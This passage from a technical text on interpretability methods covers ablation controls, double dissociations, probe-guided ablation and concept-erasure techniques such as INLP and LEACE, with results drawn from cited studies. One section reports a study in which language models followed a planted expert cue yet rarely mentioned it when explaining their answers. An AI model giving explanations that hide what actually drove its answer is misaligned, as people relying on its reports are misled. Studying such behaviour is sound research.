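Choosing tasks with equal accuracy helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the tense margins averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 3, both tasks would start at 84%. Subtracting 1 from every margin would still lower agreement accuracy by 34 points and tense accuracy by only 9, because fewer tense sentences have margins close to zero. Comparing the margins themselves, for instance as logit differences, and checking their spread is therefore better than comparing accuracies.

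*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) takes this approach in a study of whether ablations damage a language model's comprehension and production differently. It uses graded scores for both abilities instead of accuracy, and controls for severity by measuring how much each ablation changes the model's next-word probabilities overall. The comparison was still difficult, and the researchers withdrew two of their own summary measures. One depended on the arbitrary scales of the two scores, and a term that both scores contained could explain the other.

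A significant drop on agreement and a nonsignificant drop on tense don't show that the two drops differ significantly. Researchers who study individual patients with brain damage have the same problem. Their usual criterion for a dissociation was that a patient is impaired on one task and within the normal range on another. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* reports simulations in which this criterion often found dissociations in healthy controls. This happened far less often with an extra requirement from Crawford and Garthwaite that the difference between the patient's two scores be unusual compared with the same difference in controls. To apply this requirement to a network, researchers can ablate many comparable components and record the difference between the two drops for each. Huang did this with GPT-2 small and found that the chosen heads' extra damage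 on copying was within the range that random heads produced fairly often.

### Double dissociations

A double dissociation requires a second component with the opposite effect, so that ablating c1 harms only agreement and ablating c2 harms only tense. The idea comes from research on brain injury. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

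Unequal difficulty can't produce this pattern by itself. Suppose that ablating a component does general damage $d$, and that accuracy on each task depends only on $d$ and never rises as $d$ increases. Agreement accuracy is lower without c1 than without c2, so $d_1 > d_2$. Tense accuracy is lower without c2 than without c1, so $d_2 > d_1$. These can't both be true, so one scale of damage can't explain the results. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove a general version of this for experiments on visual awareness in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. They also point out that a double dissociation doesn't require showing that any effect is exactly zero. Here it would be enough for ablating c1 to harm agreement more than ablating c2 does, and to harm tense less.

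In the largest recent example in language models, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used gradients to estimate which 0.1% of neurons had the largest effect. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from a version of the problem that had a different answer, and tested the model on every other task. The table gives the average accuracy drop in points.

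| Neurons chosen for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Task difficulty probably doesn't explain the dissociations, because they run in both directions and average accuracy before the ablations was between 81% and 85% for each kind of task. The replacement value also seems to matter little, since mean and zero ablation gave similar results. The models' mistakes are also consistent with specific damage. They made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly without the language neurons, whereas they wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions without the physical reasoning neurons.

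Tasks of the same kind also tend to share vocabulary, so the neurons could reflect subject matter instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues report that overlap between the neurons for different tasks provides information that prompt similarity does not. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) similarly found in five models that the kind of task explained circuit similarity better than shared vocabulary or sentence structure did.

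These results are good evidence against general damage, but they concern broad abilities. A neuron that matters for language but not for physics might track tense, word order or the end of a phrase. Linking it to the subject's number would require a double dissociation between tasks that differ almost only in their use of number.

A double dissociation also doesn't show that two tasks have separate mechanisms. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Suppose that agreement and tense both rely on the same 100 components, plus one extra component each. Ablating the two extra components separately gives a perfect double dissociation, although each task shares 99% of its components with the other. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on two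 tasks and damaged them to see which dissociations appeared. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a 2026 paper, cites a substantial literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separable parts.

A double dissociation also does not show what either component computes. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation, but as Jonas and Kording stressed, neither transistor is specific to a game.

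### Errors that follow the variable

If ablating a component removes the subject's number, the resulting errors should depend on that number. The c3 result in the table of invented accuracies fits this pattern, since nearly all the additional errors are on plural subjects. But a network that has lost some unrelated signal may default to singular verbs and so also fail mainly on plural subjects. Zeroing component A in the earlier toy network had this effect.

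One way to separate the two explanations is to measure how much the network's score changes when only the subject's number changes. The toy network's score for the plural verb was $S = h_A + h_B + n - 5$, with $h_A = 5 + 0.5z$ and $h_B = 2z$. When the subject changes from singular ($z = -1$) to plural ($z = +1$) and the second noun ($n$) stays fixed, the score rises by 5 in the intact network, by 4 with A set to zero and by 1 with B set to zero. Zeroing A lowers accuracy by 50 points but leaves 80% of the network's sensitivity to number, while zeroing B lowers accuracy by 20 points and removes 80% of that sensitivity.

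A fallback to one verb form also does not easily explain why ablating two different components can cause opposite errors, as with units 776 and 988 in the English LSTM. Such pairs form a double dissociation between two values of the same variable.

General damage may make a network less sensitive to everything, so it helps to measure sensitivity to tense in the same way. If sensitivity to number falls and sensitivity to tense does not, the ablation has interfered with how number affects the verb. Even then, the component may not encode number itself but only support the components that do, as the LSTM unit that tracks intervening phrases does.

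### Ablating the neurons a probe ranks highest

Many studies instead rank neurons by their weights in a probe and check whether ablating the top-ranked neurons does more harm than ablating the bottom-ranked ones. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes an early version for translation and language models, in which researchers zero a growing share of neurons from the top or the bottom of the ranking and compare the losses in performance.

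Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, adds a random group. Conan trained a network on synthetic patient data to predict both whether a patient receives a treatment and the patient's outcome. Together, the two predictions give an estimate of the treatment's effect. The probed variable was a confounder, a patient characteristic that influences both treatment and outcome and so distorts the estimate unless the analysis accounts for it.

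Linear probes could read the confounder from all nine shared layers, explaining 95% of its variance in the first and 69% in the last. In each layer, Conan zeroed the 10% of neurons with the largest probe weights, the 10% with the smallest, and a random 10%. Ablating the top group changed the estimated treatment effect much more than ablating either of the others. When Conan ablated successive bands of neurons ranked by probe weight, those with the largest weights again produced the largest shifts. Conan takes this as evidence that the top neurons are causally relevant to how the network processes the confounder.

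The experiment rules out the explanation that removing any tenth of a layer would have the same effect. It also shows that the probe's ranking is somewhat useful for predicting where ablation will matter. But several other explanations remain.

The bottom group is a weak control because it may contain neurons that do very little. A neuron that is always inactive carries no information for a probe, and setting it to zero changes nothing. The random group is a better control, but its activations can still differ in size from the top group's, and later layers can respond to them more or less strongly. The top neurons may also carry other patient characteristics that the network depends on, and a probe for one of those might have selected many of the same neurons. Zeroing a neuron also removes its average activation, as well as its information about the confounder.

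A better control would use the same ranking procedure for another variable that is just as easy to decode but shouldn't affect the estimate. If ablating the neurons ranked highest for that variable changed the estimate just as much, the ranking would have found generally important neurons. Another control would keep the variable but scramble its labels.

### Directions fitted to scrambled labels

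Hewitt and Liang's control task uses random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. To test an intervention in a similar way, one can fit one direction to the true labels and another to scrambled labels, using the same procedure and activations, and ablate each in turn. If ablating the second direction lowers accuracy nearly as much as ablating the first, most of the drop may come from the fitting procedure or from the network's general sensitivity to changes at that point.

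In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh used this control in *What Would Falsify It?* to study whether language models asked to justify an answer reuse the information that led to it or construct a plausible reason afterwards.

To know in advance what caused an answer, Eftekharizadeh added to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22% without the cue. When asked why they had chosen that option, two of the models mentioned the expert in under 2% of explanations, and the third in 6.4%. The cue might still have influenced the explanations without appearing in them, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals.

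The rule was that an effect counts only to the extent that it exceeds a null, a matching intervention that carries no information about which option the cue named:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $I_C$ is the intervention on the cue, $I_0$ is the null, and $\Delta$ measures the change in the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. A value of $\Delta = 1$ means that the intervention moved these probabilities as far as naming a different wrong option in the cue would. Eftekharizadeh fixed the interventions, nulls and thresholds before looking at the test data.

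Two preliminary methods failed their controls. The first searched for a small set of components that accounted for the cue's effect on the explanation, but these components didn't outperform matched random sets by the required margin. The second moved activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This changed the explanation by about the same amount whichever option the original cue had named (0.194 against 0.189), so the change wasn't evidence that the activations carried over the cue's content.

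The main method fitted a direction for each pair of options. It treated an activation as the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the option named in the cue:

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

for question $i$ and option $c$. Subtracting the activations for two cues on the same question cancels $\alpha_i$ and leaves the difference between the options, plus noise. This model explained 94% to 97% of the variation in those differences on test questions, so the cue was highly decodable. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue.

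One null was a random direction drawn to match the overall pattern of variation in the activations. The other came from repeating the whole fitting procedure with scrambled option labels. To pass, the cue direction needed an effect distinguishable from zero, and the null's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. The null's effect also had to be small on the $\Delta$ scale. The table gives the main result for each model, including a fourth that Eftekharizadeh tested later.

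| Model | Cue's effect on answers (points) | Intervention | Effect on explanation, as a share of changing the cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | Erase | None detected | Fails |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | Replace | 0.01% | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | Erase | 0.28% | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | Replace | 0.05% | Passes |

The most informative failure was in Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest effect. Erasing the cue direction had a significantly larger effect than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions, so with only that control, the result would have looked specific to the cue. But erasing the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The two interventions changed the activations by similar amounts, so a larger edit can't explain why erasing the scrambled-label direction had so much effect.

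However, the scrambled direction may still carry some information about the cue. The procedure builds it from the same activation differences as the true direction, and nearly all the variation in those differences comes from changing the option. With at most seven options, these changes span at most six dimensions, so a scrambled direction probably lies largely within those dimensions. Erasing it could then remove part of the cue's identity. The test is therefore strict, and failing it means the experiment hasn't shown a specific effect of the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such an effect is "not established". For grammatical number the problem should be smaller, since number is one of many things that vary between ordinary sentences.

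All the effects were also tiny, which limits what the failures show about the models. Each intervention changed one direction at one word position and left the cue in the prompt, so the model could still have used the cue when it produced the explanation.

Eftekharizadeh reports that replacing the component along the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B passed the test against both nulls in all three repetitions. The scrambled-direction null reproduced only 16% to 23% of the effect. However, Eftekharizadeh also gives two other possible explanations for the result.

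The difference in effect may partly reflect the size of the edit. The replacement changed the activation about three times as much along the cue direction as along the scrambled one, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. All the directions had length 1, but the size of the change depends on how far the activation differs between the two cues along each direction. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, an equally large edit along the scrambled direction would have reproduced roughly half the effect, which is close to the limit for passing.

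The other possible explanation is that the effect comes from a signal for whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, with no information about which option the cue named. That answer was always X. The original cue said that the expert had chosen X, and the altered cue said that the expert had chosen something else, so the change affected both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer.

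## Does ablating what the probe found remove the variable?

Zeroing a whole attention head removes everything the head carries. Many researchers make a narrower cut and remove only the direction that the probe uses. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

$h \cdot w$ measures how far the activation extends along $w$. The ablation subtracts that amount along $w$, so $h' \cdot w = 0$ and the probe gives the same answer for every sentence. The usual inferences from a large or small accuracy drop both assume that $h'$ no longer contains the variable.

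### A variable stored twice

Jiang uses a two-coordinate activation to show how this assumption can fail. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and suppose the activation stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe may learn to read only the first coordinate, so that $w = (1, 0)$. Ablating $w$ gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one trained on $h'$ reads $y$ from the second coordinate and makes no mistakes. The network's accuracy falls to chance if it chooses its verb from the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. The activation still contains $y$ in both cases, so neither result shows how accurate the network would be without it.

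A different probe, which weights both coordinates equally with $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, is just as accurate, but projecting out its direction leaves $(0, 0)$. In general, let $d$ be the average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones. Ablating a probe direction $w$ changes this difference to $d - (d \cdot w)\,w$, which is zero only if $w$ points along $d$. If the averages still differ after the ablation, a new linear probe can learn something about whether the subject is singular or plural. Training rarely aligns $w$ with $d$, because the best weights also depend on how the rest of the activation varies.

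### Refitting the probe

Training a new probe on the ablated activations tests whether the ablation removed the variable. Jiang did this for small networks on three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and, after each one, outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the $S_3$ task, each symbol is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network outputs the combined rearrangement, which is one of six. In the bracket task, the network outputs how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10. In each task, the probed variable is the state the network must output.

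Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and two versions of Mamba. Each network had four layers with 128 channels, and Jiang trained four copies of each architecture on each task, for a total of 60 networks. After Jiang ablated one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of them. For the transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and for Mamba on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all the directions used by a probe with more than two classes.

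The same ablation cost networks on the bracket task close to a third of their accuracy, but at most 4.9% on Parity and $S_3$. On the usual reading, the Parity networks hardly need to know the parity, which can't be right, because parity is the answer they have to give. (An appendix also lists average drops of 19% and 32% for two architectures on Parity, so the size of the single-direction effect is less certain than the result of the refit.)

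### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction is not enough, a researcher can keep going. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the activations.
2. Project out every direction in the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

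*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the combined projection as $P = I - (R_0 + \dots + R_n)$, where $R_i$ is the projection onto the directions found in round $i$. Replacing $h$ with $Ph$ removes the directions from all rounds at once.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues were the first to run a network on activations treated this way and measure the change in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the method using a single direction, but the original experiments removed between 22 and 738 directions from BERT, which has 768 numbers per word. The table gives accuracies in percent for BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any directions were removed was 94%.

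| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
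| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt the model's performance. For example, a probe could identify phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing that information did not hurt performance.

The first row is hard to interpret, because removing almost any 738 of 768 directions would ruin the model. Elazar and colleagues also restored the erased property by adding its true value to the activations and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations. It reached only 74% there, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the relations.

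The errors after erasing part of speech are better evidence that the damage was to that property. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions and 9 points on nouns. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". A model that has lost part-of-speech information should make errors like these.

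### Erasing parity

Jiang applied INLP to the same small networks, removing at most 100 of the 128 directions. Drops are given as shares of the accuracy above chance, so 1 means the network fell to chance. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture with Parity or $S_3$, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on these representations, and that the near-zero drops from removing single directions were due to the method. The table shows some of the averages over four networks.

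| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| $S_3$, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

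The Mamba-2 results are the most convincing, because new probes were almost at chance and the networks could no longer do the task. The LSTM result on Parity is weaker than its drop suggests, because a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's own argument, the drop therefore does not show what the LSTM would do without the variable. Only three of the ten combinations reached chance within the limit in every copy.

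On brackets, removing 100 random directions was itself destructive, so Jiang also compared the methods at 32 directions. At that number, the transformer's drop was 0.829 with INLP and 0.038 with random directions. The difference was less clear for the LSTM, whose drop was 0.571 with INLP and 0.281 with random directions.

One Mamba network on Parity lost no accuracy, although INLP had removed 23 directions and a new probe reached only 0.514. The ablation was in the last of the four layers, so presumably only a normalisation step and a linear output layer came after it. A linear output layer can't use information that no linear probe can detect. The normalisation step may have turned a nonlinear trace of parity into a linear one, or the new probe may have missed a linear trace. In either case, the linear probe's failure did not mean that the network had lost access to the variable.

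Erasure was harder in pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on Parity and removed up to 256 of their 768 directions. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions, but new probes still had accuracies of 0.54 and 0.64. Across Parity and brackets, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang treats the drops in model accuracy as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. Losing only the variable might cause smaller drops, since INLP may also remove other things.

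### The most readable layer and the most fragile layer

On the bracket task, probe accuracy and ablation damage peaked at different layers in all three of Jiang's pretrained models. Researchers often plot both measures by layer and expect the peaks to coincide. Layers are numbered from 0, and accuracy drops are in percent of accuracy above chance.

| Model (last layer) | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most fragile layer | Drop there |
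|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (11) | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M (23) | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M (23) | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

These ablations each remove a single direction, so they show how fragile each layer is to removing one direction, not where the model needs the variable. The accuracy drops also varied a lot between copies, with a standard deviation of 23 points for Pythia-410M's most fragile layer. Pythia-160M's drops peaked in the last layer on both Parity and $S_3$, but they were below 4%.

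In the vision transformer that Huang and Chang studied, the late layers held copies of the count that no later computation used. That can't explain the result for Mamba's last layer, because the model computes its answer from that layer. The output layer may instead read the depth from many directions, so removing one has little effect.

Some apparent differences between layers come from the procedure. Probes decoded bracket depth perfectly from more than one layer of Jiang's four-layer Mamba, so the layer chosen as "best" varied between copies of the model. Ablation reduced accuracy by 0.12 to 0.14 when that layer was layer 2, and not at all when it was layer 3. Averaging the results across copies would have made this difference between layers look like variation between models. A probe trained on rescaled activations can also put most of its weight on channels that barely vary. For Mamba-130M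 on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so ablating that direction changed very little.

### Removing more than the variable

INLP can remove more than it needs to. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example. Let $s$ and $n$ be independent, normally distributed numbers. The subject is plural when $s$ is positive, and $n$ is something unrelated, such as tense. INLP removes one direction and stops if the activation is $(s, n)$. But if the activation is $(s + n,\ n)$, which contains the same information, INLP removes both directions and so erases $n$ as well.

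The best probe on $(s + n,\ n)$ subtracts the second number from the first, which gives $s$. Projecting out its direction leaves $n + s/2$ in both coordinates. This still depends on $s$, so a new probe can use it to get the subject's number right 65% of the time. INLP then removes the new probe's direction too.

Two newer methods avoid this by working with the difference $d$ between the class averages. For a binary variable, mean projection replaces $h$ with

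$$h - \frac{d^\top h}{d^\top d}\, d,$$

and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces it with

$$h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Both make the two class averages equal, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. In the example:

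| Method | What remains of $(s + n,\ n)$ | Subject's number | Unrelated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the probe's direction | $(n + s/2,\ n + s/2)$ | Partly readable | Mixed with $s$ |
| INLP | $(0,\ 0)$ | Gone | Gone |
| Mean projection | $(0,\ n)$ | Gone | Kept in the second place |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | Gone | Kept in both |

Parity is binary, so removing a single well-chosen direction would have hidden it from linear probes, but INLP removed 66 on average even in Mamba-2. The number of directions INLP removes therefore doesn't measure how widely a network spreads a variable, and Jiang's suggestion that wider models store parity more redundantly needs other evidence. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would be a more precise test.

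*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) made this comparison for BERT. INLP needed 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties in the table, while the other methods needed 41, 45 and 12. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after erasure, followed by accuracy after the same number of random projections. The intact model's accuracy was 94.1%.

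| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7, 4.7 | 79.5, 94.0 | 86.8, 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6, 4.9 | 65.4, 93.9 | 71.0, 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0, 90.2 | 86.9, 94.1 | 90.2, 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, random projections lowered accuracy more than INLP's targeted ones, so INLP's accuracy drops are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE lowered accuracy more than random projections every time, and after either method, new probes scored at or near the accuracy of guessing the most common value. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the erased property, accuracy recovered to about 97%.

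Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so their estimated importance depended heavily on the method. Most of INLP's damage was therefore unnecessary for defeating a linear probe. Some of that extra damage may still come from losing information about grammatical relations, because INLP removes more from the activations and can erase nonlinear traces that the other methods leave. The figures come from single runs, and random projections are a lenient control because a few dozen of them barely change the activations.

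Even a precise method can't always remove one feature without changing others. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose directions have a cosine of $\rho$. Projecting out the first shrinks the second to $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$ of its length, which is 80% when $\rho = 0.6$ but only 14% when $\rho = 0.99$. A more general linear edit can remove the first feature and preserve the second exactly, but it has to amplify some other direction by $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, which is about sevenfold when $\rho = 0.99$.

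### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal erasure would be complete, removing all of the variable, and selective, changing nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both properties in BERT, using sentences like "the boy with the keys" followed by a gap for the verb. The goal was to erase the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", while preserving that of the other noun, "keys".

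They trained separate validation probes for the two properties. If a validation probe gives probability $p$ to "plural" after an erasure, completeness is

$$c = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert,$$

which is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when it is certain. Selectivity measures how little the other probe's probabilities change, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero.

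Canby and colleagues also tested counterfactual methods, which try to change singular to plural or the reverse instead of erasing number. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM moves the activation in whatever direction most changes a nonlinear probe's answer. The scores are for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

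| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | Change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | Change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

RLACE, another linear erasure method, searches for the directions whose removal most hinders a competing probe. Making an intervention stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep did best in the last three layers, and methods like FGSM did best in the first nine.

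A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 83% on average. INLP may nevertheless have removed the information. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on intact activations and did not refit them, so a probe may be confidently wrong about activations unlike those it was trained on. A refitted probe tests whether the information is still available, while a fixed one gives a better idea of how the network's later layers will respond, since their weights are also fixed and were trained on normal activations.

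Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure itself is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence with the other grammatical number, but no English sentence has a subject whose number is missing. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE only to a medical dataset for the same reason. A patient can lack a symptom, whereas changing someone's occupation replaces one value with another.

### What a linear probe cannot see

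Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for singular subjects and either $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, for plural ones. The average activation is zero for both classes, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained on equal numbers of singular and plural examples learns a weight of zero. A later layer that computes the absolute value can still recover perfectly whether the subject is singular or plural.

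Variables can reappear after linear erasure. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags at one of BERT's first seven layers, and probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the word was unmasked. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spatially extended an object is. After one more attention step, a linear probe could recover that measure nearly as well as without the erasure. Later layers can rebuild a variable from nonlinear traces, or from other positions if the erasure didn't cover them.

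Nonlinear erasure is improving, though *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tests methods for removing gender from representations of short biographies while keeping profession, and for removing a writer's race from representations of social media posts. After the best earlier methods were applied, nonlinear probes still scored 8 to 14 points above chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the representation to reduce a measure of its linear and nonlinear dependence on the variable being erased, and it brought the probes down to chance. It also removed some information about profession, though less from newer language models' representations than from BERT's.

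*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a version of the activation without the variable, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that version and the variable's value. The paper proves that the encoded version keeps all the other information in the activation if the reconstruction is perfect and the encoded version is independent of the variable. The proof assumes that the variable is independent of that other information, which is rarely true of language.

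Both methods come from work on fairness, which only requires that new classifiers can't recover the attribute. But an ablation has to return an activation that the network's existing layers can use. Simai and colleagues' decoder produces one only after receiving a value for the variable, so it changes the subject's number instead of removing it.

For now, linear erasure with strict checks is the more practical option. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies LEACE to a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. It counts an erasure as complete only if a new probe scores within 0.02 of chance on held-out data. It compares each accuracy loss with the losses from 999 matched erasures that do not target the concept. For erasures in an earlier layer, it treats the losses as lower bounds on how much the network relies on the concept, because later nonlinear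 layers may use what the eraser left.

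## What does a small drop, or none, show?

Accuracy can stay the same when a researcher ablates a component that the network uses. The test may miss the effect because scores are at the ceiling or floor, or because the ablation leaves the variable in the activations. Even with a complete ablation and a sensitive measure, accuracy may not drop if other components carry the same information or change their output to compensate for the missing one.

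### Two components that carry the same variable

Suppose components A and B each hold the subject's number, so that $h_A = h_B = z$, where $z$ is again $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular. A later layer adds them to get $s = h_A + h_B$ and turns $s$ into a preference for the plural or singular verb. Plural and singular subjects are equally common, so mean ablation sets a component to 0. The table shows three rules the later layer might follow. Each cell gives the margin in favour of the correct verb, then the accuracy. At a margin of 0, the network picks a verb at random.

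| Rule | Nothing ablated | A or B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: any nonzero $s$ gives the full preference | 2, 100% | 2, 100% | 0, 50% |
| Sum: the preference is $s$ itself | 2, 100% | 1, 100% | 0, 50% |
| AND: only $s = \pm 2$ gives a preference | 2, 100% | 0, 50% | 0, 50% |

A probe reads number perfectly from A and from B under all three rules. Under the OR rule, ablating either component alone doesn't lower accuracy, but ablating both reduces it to chance, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Measuring the logit difference wouldn't help, because it doesn't change under single ablations either. Nor would gradients, because the preference is flat around $s = \pm 2$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that a backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect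 in the intact network.

Under the AND rule, ablating either A or B lowers accuracy by 50 points, from perfect to chance. If these drops measured shares of responsibility, A and B would each be 100% responsible. The two drops add up to 100 points, but ablating both components lowers accuracy by only 50.

The sum rule looks like the OR rule if one measures only accuracy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found something like this in vision-language models when the image contradicted what the model had learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers ablated a group of 21 heads that promoted the learned answer. Of the answers that this flipped, 85.5% could not be flipped by ablating any single head. But single ablations still reduced the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads contributed partially. In PaliGemma 3B, the share that no single ablation could flip was only 35.3%, and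 one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns among the connections of GPT-2 small. They searched once by replacing activations in a normal run with those from an altered prompt, and once by restoring normal activations in a run on the altered prompt. In the table above, restoring A after ablating both components raises the margin from 0 to 2 under the OR rule but leaves it at 0 under the AND rule. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled connections found only by restoring as OR, those found only by replacing as AND, and those found by both methods as sums.

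They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the output little, while removing one AND connection changed it about as much as removing two. OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function. The labels are approximate, because sums are misclassified if one search returns many more connections than the other.

### Direct and total effect

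An attention head can influence the verb by directly raising the score of "greets" or by changing what later components do. Its direct effect is the change in the output from ablating the head while holding every other component at its value from the intact run. Its total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. An ordinary accuracy drop reflects the total effect.

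Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

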